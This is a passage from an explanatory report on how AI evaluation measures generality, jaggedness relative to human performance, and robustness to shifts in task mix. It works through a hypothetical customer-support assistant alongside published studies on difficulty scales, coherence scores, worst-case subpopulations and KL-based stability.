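The researchers also examined 419 classifiers trained on the iris data, a standard set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They scored the same answers using two measures of difficulty. With the first measure, a flower is difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. Mean normalized generality was 0.75, the most capable classifier was a neural network, and the most general was a type of decision tree. With the second measure, a flower is difficult if a decision tree needs many steps to classify it. The most capable classifier was now a linear discriminant, and the most general was a support vector machine.

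The support assistant's scores can change even more. Suppose the company ranks the five request types by difficulty in the order billing, passwords, refunds, technical faults and unsupported languages, and gives each type one unit on a scale from 0 to 5. The assistant's capability is 3.23, which is five times its mean competence of 64.6%. Its spread is 1.05 and its normalized generality is 0.90. The company then learns that most requests in unsupported languages are simple questions, easier than anything else it receives, so it moves them to the bottom of the scale and the other types up by one unit. Capability is still 3.23, but spread rises to 2.56 and normalized generality falls to −0.38.

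Stretching the scale without changing the order has a smaller effect on generality. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, an early report on the idea, notes that even switching to a logarithmic scale changes capability. If each type in the company's original ranking took up twice as much of the scale as the one before, the assistant's capability would drop from 65% of the scale's length to 35%, but its normalized generality would drop only from 0.90 to 0.84.

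Another problem with the original ranking is that it also runs from the assistant's highest success rate to its lowest. Any set of success rates sorted that way has a normalized generality of at least zero, so a company that ranks difficulty by its own assistant's failures can't get a bad score. It has to use some other standard, and the obvious candidate is how hard people find the task.

### Does human difficulty apply to machines?

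A scale of human difficulty is only useful here if AI systems tend to fail on the tasks that people find hard, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) observe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that language models can solve college-level mathematical problems but still struggle with some basic arithmetic.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) consider the objection that a common scale for people and machines is wishful thinking. They reply that the errors of people and AI systems are correlated, provided the evaluator finds a good proxy for difficulty. They cite earlier experiments on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, and work by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which the systems succeeded less often on tasks that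 took people longer.

This evidence supports the claim that AI systems do worse, on average, as tasks get harder for people, but it doesn't show that they succeed on every easy task. A system could follow this trend closely and still fail every time on some small group of easy tasks, which is the kind of failure generality was supposed to rule out.

A low generality score can therefore mean that the system is erratic or that the difficulty scale is wrong for it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ran into this problem with a test in which rats had to remember up to 72 odors. Researchers usually score the test as if a rat succeeds up to the limit of its memory and fails beyond it. But for most of the ten rats, success hardly depended on the number of odors, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues question whether the rats have a fixed memory capacity. In their view, mean normalized generality indicates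 how much of a group's behavior the difficulty scale explains, so it is partly a test of the scale.

### Replacing one scale with many

Zhou and colleagues address the problem by rating each question on 18 scales instead of one. Eleven scales cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning and modeling other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long a fully competent person would need, and atypicality, which reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere. Atypicality matters because a model may have memorized a familiar question. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. A puzzle about a character's false belief might be rated 4 for modeling other people's beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

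When difficulty is measured on several scales, each of a question's demands has to be compared with the matching ability. For example, if a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though the question might have looked easy on a single scale.

Having people rate every question would have been very expensive, so the researchers wrote detailed rubrics with examples for each level and had GPT-4o apply them. It rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people independently rated a sample and then agreed on a consensus rating. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus. This shows that GPT-4o applied the rubrics much as people would, but not that the rubrics capture what makes a question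 difficult for a language model. Whether the ratings predict success is better evidence of that.

The researchers tested 15 language models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, and plotted a curve for each model on each scale. At each level they used only questions on which no other demand was higher, so that the demand being measured would dominate. They defined ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, ability in natural science was 4.3, based on 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If the test repeated its 699 hardest questions 500 times each, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. This removes one way an evaluator's choice of questions can change the result.

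A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the time at that level, so it isn't reliable all the way up to 4.3. The steepness of the curve also matters, as it does for spread, and it varied from scale to scale. Attention had steep curves, so its levels separated likely successes from likely failures well. Knowledge of social science had the flattest curves.

To see whether the ratings could predict success on individual questions, the researchers trained a simple predictor for each model, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard it was to guess the answer. They compared it with a predictor based on word embeddings (numerical representations of a question's words) and with a version of Llama they had trained on the text of the questions. Each score below is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A predictor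 that guessed at random would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The scores are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The ratings had no advantage over the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but they had one when the questions changed, which is when a company most needs a prediction. Their predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained Llama.

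With a score of 0.747, the predictor is still far from reliably identifying which questions a system will get wrong. Given one success and one failure from a new benchmark, it would rate the failure as the more likely success about a quarter of the time. It also did worse on some of the strongest models. For GPT-4o the score fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very difficult questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. Today's models are considerably stronger than o1, so they would probably be even harder to predict with the same questions. The researchers propose extending the scales to level 10 and above.

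### Follow-up work in 2026

*Nature* has since published the paper, according to *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved. Several groups have built on the method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the same rated questions in work on measuring AI systems' propensities, meaning what they tend to do rather than what they can do.

The levels were originally spaced by a rule of thumb that about a tenth as many people should be able to reach each level as the one below. Nobody had checked this separately for each scale, so a level 4 in one ability might be far rarer than a level 4 in another. To check the spacing, Romero and colleagues collected results from school tests and other assessments, and asked a language model to estimate how the whole world's population would have done on the same questions. They report that the best versions of this method had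 low errors on groups whose results they already knew, but those groups included only people who had taken the tests, and most of the world's population has not.

Prunty and colleagues studied which jobs suit which AI systems. They wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities, such as working memory, and used them to profile six AI systems. They found larger differences between capabilities than between families of models. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was to their work, because rating the employees' tasks with the same rubrics, which would have been ideal, was impractical. As they acknowledge, the resulting scores can't show whether a system meets the level that a task demands. A system could score well for a job and still fall short on something the job requires, so they recommend using the scores only to choose what to try out first.

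They also respond to the worry that using one language model to rate the questions that test others is circular. They answer that the rating model only applies rubrics written by human experts. This is a reasonable defense of the standards, but a rating model could still overlook the same source of difficulty that causes the models under test to fail.

The experts could overlook it too. The *ADELE technical blog*, by members of the original team, describes the method's basic assumption: a moderate number of abilities, chosen in advance, underlie all cognitive tasks. None of the 18 original scales is specifically about the language someone writes in, so a billing question in Welsh might get much the same ratings as one in English, and the support assistant's failures on it would look like bad luck. The researchers designed the method so that others could extend it, so the company could add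 a scale for language, but it would first have to notice that language was the problem.

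## How uneven are AI models compared with people, and is the unevenness shrinking?

An evaluator can give people and AI systems the same tasks and compare the results, instead of rating how demanding each question is. People are also better at some things than others, so an uneven system is not necessarily unusual. A system surprises users when it fails at things most people find easy but succeeds at things most people find hard. Researchers call this jaggedness, after an experiment with 758 consultants who used a language model. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that the consultants did much better on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it could not.

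### An index of jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on this. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, start with a model's score $x_i$ on task $i$, subtract the average human score $\mu_i$, and divide by the standard deviation of human scores, $\sigma_i$. The result is a z-score, which gives the model's distance from the average person in standard deviations. They then clip it at a limit $C$, for example 3, so that one vastly superhuman result can't dominate:

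$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar z'\right)^2}$$

The score runs from 0 to $C$. A model scores 0 if it is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method by comparing two Gemini models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The human average is 6.24 correct answers on AIME 2025 (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2% of puzzles solved on ARC-AGI-1 (standard deviation 22.8 percentage points).

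| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean z-score | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two z-scores. It fell by 0.6 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on mathematics.

This can't establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues don't claim that it does; they leave measuring real models to later research. The number of tasks is small, and the tests have ceilings. Full marks on both would give z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 in mathematics but 2.59 in visual reasoning. Almost any large improvement therefore had to make it look smoother. Even a model with full marks on both tests would have a $J$ of 0.47, because the human scores differ between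 the tests.

The two human groups also differ in expertise. Morris and colleagues treat the mathematics competitors as experts, while the puzzle solvers represent people in general. Ordinary adults would presumably do much worse at the mathematics. If comparing the models with ordinary adults put both models at the limit of 3, $J$ would be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.

The limit will matter more as models improve, because a model that beat people by more than three standard deviations on every task would have a $J$ of 0, however much its lead varied. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which concluded that the best models meet or exceed human performance on doctoral-level science questions, multimodal reasoning and competition mathematics. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and mention a median-based alternative.

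The choice of people can also hide a weakness. Suppose the support company measures its own staff on the same five request types:

| Request type | Assistant | Staff average | Staff standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 98% | 96% | 2 points | 1 |
| Passwords | 95% | 97% | 2 points | −1 |
| Refunds | 80% | 90% | 5 points | −2 |
| Technical faults | 40% | 70% | 10 points | −3 |
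| Unsupported language | 10% | 10% | 5 points | 0 |

The mean z-score is −1 and $J$ is 1.41. The assistant's performance on its worst type of request counts as average because the staff can't read those languages either. If the company compared the assistant with multilingual staff who succeed on 90% of such requests, the z-score for that type would be −16, clipped to −3. The mean would fall to −1.6, but $J$ would rise only to 1.50, which probably understates the problem for a customer who writes in Welsh.

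A low $J$ isn't necessarily good either. Morris and colleagues worry about a system with superhuman skill in one area and too little common sense to use it safely. But they also suggest that a jagged system may depend on people to fill its gaps, while a smoother one could carry out complex plans by itself.

### A score that punishes weak areas

$J$ measures unevenness separately from overall ability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combines the two, on the grounds that excellence in one area shouldn't make up for complete failure in another. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with the versatility of a well-educated adult. The measure takes a system's scores $s_i$ in $n$ areas and averages them in a way that depends on an exponent $p$:

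$$M_p = \left(\frac{t_1^{\,p} + t_2^{\,p} + \cdots + t_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad \text{where } t_i \text{ is the larger of } s_i \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, weak areas pull the result down more. In the limit at $p = 0$ it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. The small floor $\varepsilon$ keeps a single zero from making the result zero or undefined. The final score averages $M_p$ over the whole range:

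$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp$$

For the support assistant, $M_p$ is 64.6% at $p = 1$, 49.5% at $p = 0$ and 31.6% at $p = -1$, and the coherence score is 49%. For an assistant that succeeded on 64.6% of every type, $M_p$ would be 64.6% at every $p$.

Fourati applied the measure to scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025 for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas of ability, including reasoning, memory and vision. The ordinary average is 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. Their coherence scores are 7% and 24%.

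Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its score of zero for storing long-term memories. It had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Fourati also considers an imaginary successor that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but by the same formula its coherence score would be about 55%. Giving a model some form of lasting memory could therefore more than double its coherence score in a single release, even if its other abilities did not improve.

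The size of the penalty also depends on the floor, which Fourati sets at one millionth. If the floor were 1%, GPT-5 would score about 36% instead of 24%, and an evaluator could not determine which floor is right by testing GPT-5. The published figures fit ability scores that run from 0 to 1, but the paper states the formula for scores from 0 to 100, where the same floor would be a hundred times lower relative to full marks.

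Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and an average of ability scores are different quantities, though both are percentages, and the figures would not have been close with a higher floor.

Fourati scored the paper's newest models, from late 2025, on 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest coherence score, 67%. Its ordinary average is 72%, so unevenness lowers its score only a little. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 55% on the same tests but has a coherence score of about 33%. The newer model looks more even, but much of the improvement comes from two tests on which the older one did very badly. Scores rose from 0.5% to 23.4% on a set of hard contest problems,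 and from 11.4% to 72.7% on a test of understanding computer screens. Google also chose the benchmarks, and a developer has some reason to choose tests on which its new model does well.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to any single number of this kind. They argue that producing one requires dividing up the possible tasks, weighting them and choosing a formula, perhaps one that penalizes severe incompetence, and that other, about equally plausible choices would give a very different result. The effect of the floor on GPT-5's score supports this argument. They also object to using people as the standard, because people have blind spots too, and nobody counts our inability to detect electric fields in water against human intelligence. That is a good argument against treating $J$ as a measure of intelligence, but a weaker one against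 using $J$ to predict what will surprise users, who are people and tend to expect human patterns of ability.

### Why more knowledge might not make a model more even

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a theory of why surprising failures could persist as models improve. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The model is reliable near a pylon and less so in the middle of a long span. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is

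$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ meters.}$$

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark with one question per span would make the bridge look safer than it feels to its users. A user who could accept an average span of up to 6 meters would approve the bridge based on the benchmark's figure, then find that the average span they encountered was longer than that.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer drifts at random from each task to the next, so neighboring tasks have similar answers. The system has the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known point on each side. For a task at distance $a$ from one point and $b$ from the other, the expected squared error is $ab/(a+b)$. This error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and it averages $X/6$ over a gap of length $X$.

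Users whose tasks fall evenly along the line land in long gaps more often than in short ones. The average gap they experience, $X^*$, is

$$E[X^*] = E[X]\,(1 + \mathrm{CV}^2)$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the known points fall completely at random, CV is 1, and the gap a user experiences is twice the average gap.

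If the number of pylons doubles and the spans shrink to 1 meter and 4 meters, the average span falls to 2.5 meters and the experienced average to 3.4. Every error is half what it was, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones and still make up 80% of the distance users travel. Gans concludes that, in this sense, greater scale reduces errors without reducing jaggedness.

The conclusion depends on an assumption about where new knowledge goes. Gans has known points fall at random with the same density everywhere, and treats scale as an increase in that density. More knowledge then shrinks the gaps without changing the shape of their distribution, so CV stays at 1. A developer who knew where the long spans were could put all the new pylons there:

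| Bridge | Spans in each 10 meters | Average span | Experienced span | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 1.36 |
| Twice the pylons, same pattern | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.36 |
| Twice the pylons, all new ones in the long span | 2, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 | 2.5 | 2.53 | 1.01 |

Gans analyzes this case too, and finds that as overall density rises, filling long gaps becomes more valuable relative to adding knowledge everywhere. Developers can look for tasks their models fail and train on more of them, so real improvements are unlikely to follow the second row exactly. How close they come to the third row depends on how many long gaps developers can find.

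Even when the ratio stays the same, users may notice far fewer failures. Suppose a user can tolerate an expected squared error of up to 1. On the original bridge, the error exceeds that limit across 57% of the distance, all of it in the long spans. After the number of pylons doubles in the same pattern, the error never exceeds the limit, so coverage rises from 43% to 100% even though the bridge is exactly as jagged as before in Gans's sense. Whether unevenness is shrinking therefore depends on whether it means the ratio between errors, the difference between them, or the share of tasks on which a system is unacceptable.

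The inspection paradox also depends on users being spread evenly over the tasks. The support assistant's customers mostly ask about things it handles well, so a test that weights every type of question equally makes it look worse than it is for them. In practice, the direction of the error depends on whether a model's knowledge is concentrated in the areas its users ask about, as it often will be for a commercial product.

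### What measurements show about the trend

One study finds that differences between models have become less uniform. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrows a method from intelligence research. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this with a common factor called *g*. Krakauer asked how much of the variation between language models' scores a single factor could explain, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding:

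| Period | Models | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer sees the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign of specialization, and links it to models that arrived in 2024 and were trained to reason at length before answering. He also warns that four models are too few to confirm this. Several of the tests had also become easy for the best models. When nearly every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, which weakens the correlations even if no model has specialized.

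Another limitation is that a high figure means only that the models rank in much the same order on every test, not that each model is even across tests. If all the models failed completely in Welsh and ranked identically on everything else, a single factor would explain all the variation between them, but each would still be jagged.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared scores on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark for 34 models released between 2024 and 2026. The two scores correlated at 0.72, so models that were better at one were usually better at the other. But the slope of the relationship was five times as steep for Google's models as for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's models went from relatively strong in science to relatively strong in coding, while Anthropic's shifted toward coding and then back. If this pattern holds beyond these two benchmarks, a model's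 profile depends a good deal on what its developer was working on that year, and there is no particular reason to expect unevenness to shrink or grow steadily.

Creative tasks seem at first to show unevenness growing. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of 19 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. It counted how many distinct, coherent ideas each model produced before repeating itself or becoming incoherent. Weaker models produced few ideas on every question, while stronger models produced many on some questions and very few on others. The stronger models also had different specialties. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience.

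Because these scores have no upper limit, a model that averages 30 ideas can have a wider range than one that averages three, even if their relative unevenness is the same. Tests with a maximum score have the opposite bias, as the Gemini example showed, because a model near the top can't vary much. An evaluator could find growing or shrinking unevenness in the same series of models just by choosing one kind of test or the other.

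Some current models are uneven in ways that a single score doesn't show. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) used a common creativity test in which the test-taker lists ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. GPT-5.4 ranked first of 55 models, but in one set of 40 attempts it included the word "quasar" 39 times and used only 98 different words out of a possible 400. The paper also compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised the average test score from 77.4 to 81.4 but damaged the closely related ability to vary answers, cutting the number of different words from 296 to 97.

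### A toy model of uneven learning

Researchers rarely know what a large model would have to learn to get everything right. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a task for which this is known. In each round of an invented game, a small neural network sees four numbers spread over five slots. A high total in the first slot turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next round, and the network has to predict those odds.

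The trained networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the maximum the study allowed for a pass. But on sequences that Tsiokos constructed to test them, the worst error was about 0.25, which is the entire difference between the two sets of odds. In those cases a network predicted roughly as if the switch were in the wrong position.

Tsiokos then used a simple statistical probe to examine what the networks had learned. The probe could recover the first slot's total from their internal states 97–98% of the time, but the totals of the other slots, which didn't affect the prediction, only 5–10% of the time. Most of the totals the networks misread were close to a boundary between high, middling and low. Giving the networks the exact totals removed many of the failures, but not all.

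These networks have a few dozen internal units, and Tsiokos leaves open whether anything similar happens in larger systems. The result shows that a network with a tiny average error can still fail completely on particular inputs, even when the rule is simple and training examples are unlimited. It is not evidence about whether each generation of large models is more even than the last.

### Is jaggedness a passing phase?

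Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge the view that it is limited to one stage of development, because a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that AI's strengths and weaknesses will continue to differ from those of humans, and that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. They add that such a failure wouldn't show that the system lacked general intelligence.

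*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends retesting any claim that AI can't do something whenever a new model appears, because later models can often do tasks that earlier ones couldn't. Gemini, for example, went from 41% to 75% on visual puzzles. Unevenness could still be permanent, because new weaknesses can come to light as old ones disappear.

The way researchers choose tests makes it harder to tell whether the unevenness is shrinking. Krakauer describes how benchmarks become too easy within months and others replace them. If the replacements are always tasks that people find easy and current models fail, models will keep looking jagged no matter how few such tasks remain. If evaluators keep the old tests instead, scores will bunch together near the maximum and models will look smoother than they are. To find out, evaluators would have to draw a large sample of tasks without regard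 to what current models can do, keep the same human comparison group throughout, and include enough difficult tasks that several generations of models could improve without reaching the maximum score.

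## How far must the inputs shift before performance becomes unacceptable?

An uneven system can serve people well as long as they keep asking for things it does well. Two measures show how much the requests would have to change before it stopped serving them well. One is the failure rate on the worst part of current traffic, such as the worst tenth. The other is the size of the smallest change in the mix of requests that would push the overall failure rate past a chosen limit. The support assistant now fails on 11.4% of requests. Suppose the company could tolerate 25%.

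### The worst share of the traffic

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider every part of the data that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the whole, and take the model's average loss on the worst of these parts. Loss can be any measure of error. For the support assistant it is the failure rate, $r_i = 1 - c_i$. If $P_i$ is a type's share of current traffic and $P'_i$ its share of the chosen part,

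$$W_\alpha = \max_{P'} \sum_i P'_i\, r_i \quad \text{where } P'_i \le \frac{P_i}{\alpha} \text{ for every type}$$

Unsupported languages account for 3% of traffic, so they can make up at most 30% of a group that contains 10% of traffic.

To find the worst group, an evaluator fills it with the worst types first. The assistant's worst tenth consists of all requests in unsupported languages (3% of traffic, 90% failure) and all technical faults (7% of traffic, 60% failure):

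$$\frac{0.03 \times 90\% + 0.07 \times 60\%}{0.10} = 69\%$$

The worst fifth also includes refunds, and fails 44.5% of the time. The worst half fails 20.8% of the time.

Li and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ by thinking of a real group that the system ought to serve. In one of their data sets, the rarest combination of race and an age of at least 50 makes up 5% of patients, so they use 5%. An evaluator with no such group in mind can start from the limit instead and find $\alpha^*$, the smallest share for which the worst-case average is still acceptable. For a limit of 25%, the three weakest types fill the first 20% of traffic, and password requests, which fail 5% of the time, dilute them until the average reaches the limit:

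$$\frac{0.089 + 0.05\,(\alpha^* - 0.20)}{\alpha^*} = 0.25, \qquad \alpha^* = 0.395$$

The assistant therefore fails at most 25% of the time on any group that makes up at least 39.5% of its traffic. A smaller $\alpha^*$ is better, because the guarantee then covers smaller groups. Overall failure will also stay within the 25% limit if no type's share of traffic grows to more than about 2.5 times its present size (1/0.395).

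### Estimating the worst share when no one has listed the groups

With five request types, an evaluator can measure each failure rate directly. Li and colleagues designed their method for groups defined by many attributes at once, such as age, race and genetic markers, where hardly any two people have the same combination. With only one result for most combinations, an evaluator can't directly measure the model's average performance on each.

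Their estimator works in two stages. An evaluator first trains a second model on part of the data to predict the loss from the attributes. The evaluator then applies that model to the rest of the data, picks out the share with the highest predicted losses and averages the predictions for that share. Errors in the predictions therefore make the average wrong. Suppose the second model predicts failure rates of 50% for technical faults and 80% for unsupported languages, each ten points too low. The evaluator would still pick the right tenth of the traffic, but would estimate its failure rate at 59% instead of 69%.

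To correct this, Li and colleagues add the average difference between actual and predicted loss within the chosen share. This adds ten points here and brings the estimate back to 69%. They then swap the two parts of the data, repeat the procedure and average the results, so every case contributes to both stages.

Statisticians call such an estimator debiased because an error in the predictions no longer carries over directly to the result. Such an error matters only if it puts the wrong cases into the worst share, and mix-ups near the boundary have little effect on the estimate because cases just inside and outside it have similar failure rates. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, even when the predictions improve more slowly.

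The correction can't reveal a group that the second model has overlooked. If that model mistook refunds for the worst tenth, the corrected estimate would be 20%. So, apart from chance, the remaining error makes a system look better than it is. Li and colleagues also estimate $\alpha^*$ from the uncorrected version, so that estimate doesn't have the same protection.

### Warfarin doses and satellite images

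Li and colleagues tried their method on data from 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold from one patient to another. Earlier work had found that a linear model predicted the dose at least as well on average as more complicated models. Li and colleagues estimated that the linear model did no worse than the others even for the worst-served 5% of patients. But all four models they compared did much worse on that group, with losses up to six times the average. A hospital could take these results as a reason to prefer the linear model, but also as a reason not to trust any of the four with every patient.

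Their second experiment is a better test because it includes later data. Four models had to recognize 62 kinds of land use in satellite images. Li and colleagues estimated worst-case losses from 11,483 images taken up to 2013, then compared the models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018:

| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Average loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa 2016–18 | Loss in Africa 2016–18 |
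|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the older images, but the worst-case estimates favored CLIP WiSE-FT, which did perform best on the later images. It led by a modest three points of accuracy overall and five in Africa, and by a wider margin in loss, because the loss also penalizes confident mistakes. The comparison covers only four models, and the researchers included CLIP because earlier studies had found it robust, so the result was not very surprising.

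### The smallest harmful shift

It is hard to say in advance how large a shift to prepare for. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that people find it easier to say how much failure they can tolerate. They define stability as the smallest KL divergence from current conditions that pushes average loss up to a limit $\ell$:

$$I = \min_{P'} \mathrm{KL}(P' \,\|\, P) \quad \text{where } \sum_i P'_i\, r_i \ge \ell$$

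Trying every possible mix would take a long time if there were many types, but an equivalent formula, called the dual, requires a search over only one number, $\lambda$:

$$I = \max_{\lambda} \left[\lambda \ell - \ln \sum_i P_i\, e^{\lambda r_i}\right]$$

The best $\lambda$ also gives the mix that reaches the limit with the smallest shift:

$$P'_i = \frac{P_i\, e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j P_j\, e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

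This is an exponential tilt, which multiplies each type's share by a factor that grows exponentially with its failure rate. For the support assistant and a limit of 25%, $\lambda$ is about 1.96. The tilt multiplies billing by 1.04 and unsupported languages by 5.8, then scales all the shares down so they add up to 100%. The sum in the formula is 1.40, so stability is 0.490 − 0.337, or about 0.153 nats.

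Both measures describe a mix of requests on which the assistant fails exactly 25% of the time, but the two mixes look quite different:

| Request type | Current traffic | Worst 39.5% of traffic | Smallest shift in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Passwords | 30% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| Refunds | 10% | 25.3% | 10.6% |
| Technical faults | 7% | 17.7% | 16.2% |
| Unsupported language | 3% | 7.6% | 12.5% |

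The worst-share calculation caps the growth of every request type at the same factor, so it has to remove billing questions entirely and replace them with password requests. The tilt can quadruple the rarest type while leaving most of the traffic about the same. The company would probably find the tilted mix more plausible, since a surge in one kind of request is easier to imagine than billing questions disappearing.

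The stability is 0.153 nats, so any smaller change in the mix of types keeps failure below 25%. A larger change isn't necessarily harmful. If customers asked only about billing, the shift would be 0.69 nats, and failure would fall to 2%. The launch in a new country from the first section, which took unsupported languages from 3% to 23% of traffic at billing's expense, is a shift of 0.32 nats and raises failure to 29%. The same kind of change would raise failure to 25% at 0.21 nats. To judge whether 0.153 nats is a large shift, the company could calculate how far its traffic has moved from one year to the next.

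### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, developed a measure for statistical findings that is closely related to stability. It is based on how far the data would have to shift to bring an estimate, such as the benefit of a treatment, to zero. The s-value is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the smallest KL divergence that does this. It runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. If the estimate is the assistant's failure rate minus 25%, the s-value is $e^{-0.153}$, or 0.86.

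Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest, from experience, treating any s-value above 0.6 as a warning, but say the threshold should depend on how much shift people expect. An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to a shift of 0.51 nats, which is enough to raise the assistant's failure rate to about 39%. The assistant would therefore count as unstable if the highest acceptable failure rate were below 39%.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler also calculate s-values in which only one variable's distribution may change. These help decide which data to collect before moving to a new place. If the s-value for language were high and the one for time of day were close to zero, the company could find out what languages people use in the new country and ignore when they write. Gupta and Rothenhäusler then reweight the existing data as little as possible to match what is known about the new place. If the company learned only that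 20% of requests would be in unsupported languages, the closest mix would shrink the other four types by the same proportion, and the expected failure rate would be 25.2%.

### Why failures have to be counted by type

All of these figures for the assistant are based on failure rates for types of request. Both measures would be useless for detecting concentration if an evaluator instead used the individual results, recording 1 for each failure and 0 for each success.

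The assistant fails on 11.4% of requests, so the worst tenth of individual requests consists entirely of failures. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that this happens for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. If $f$ is its average failure rate, then

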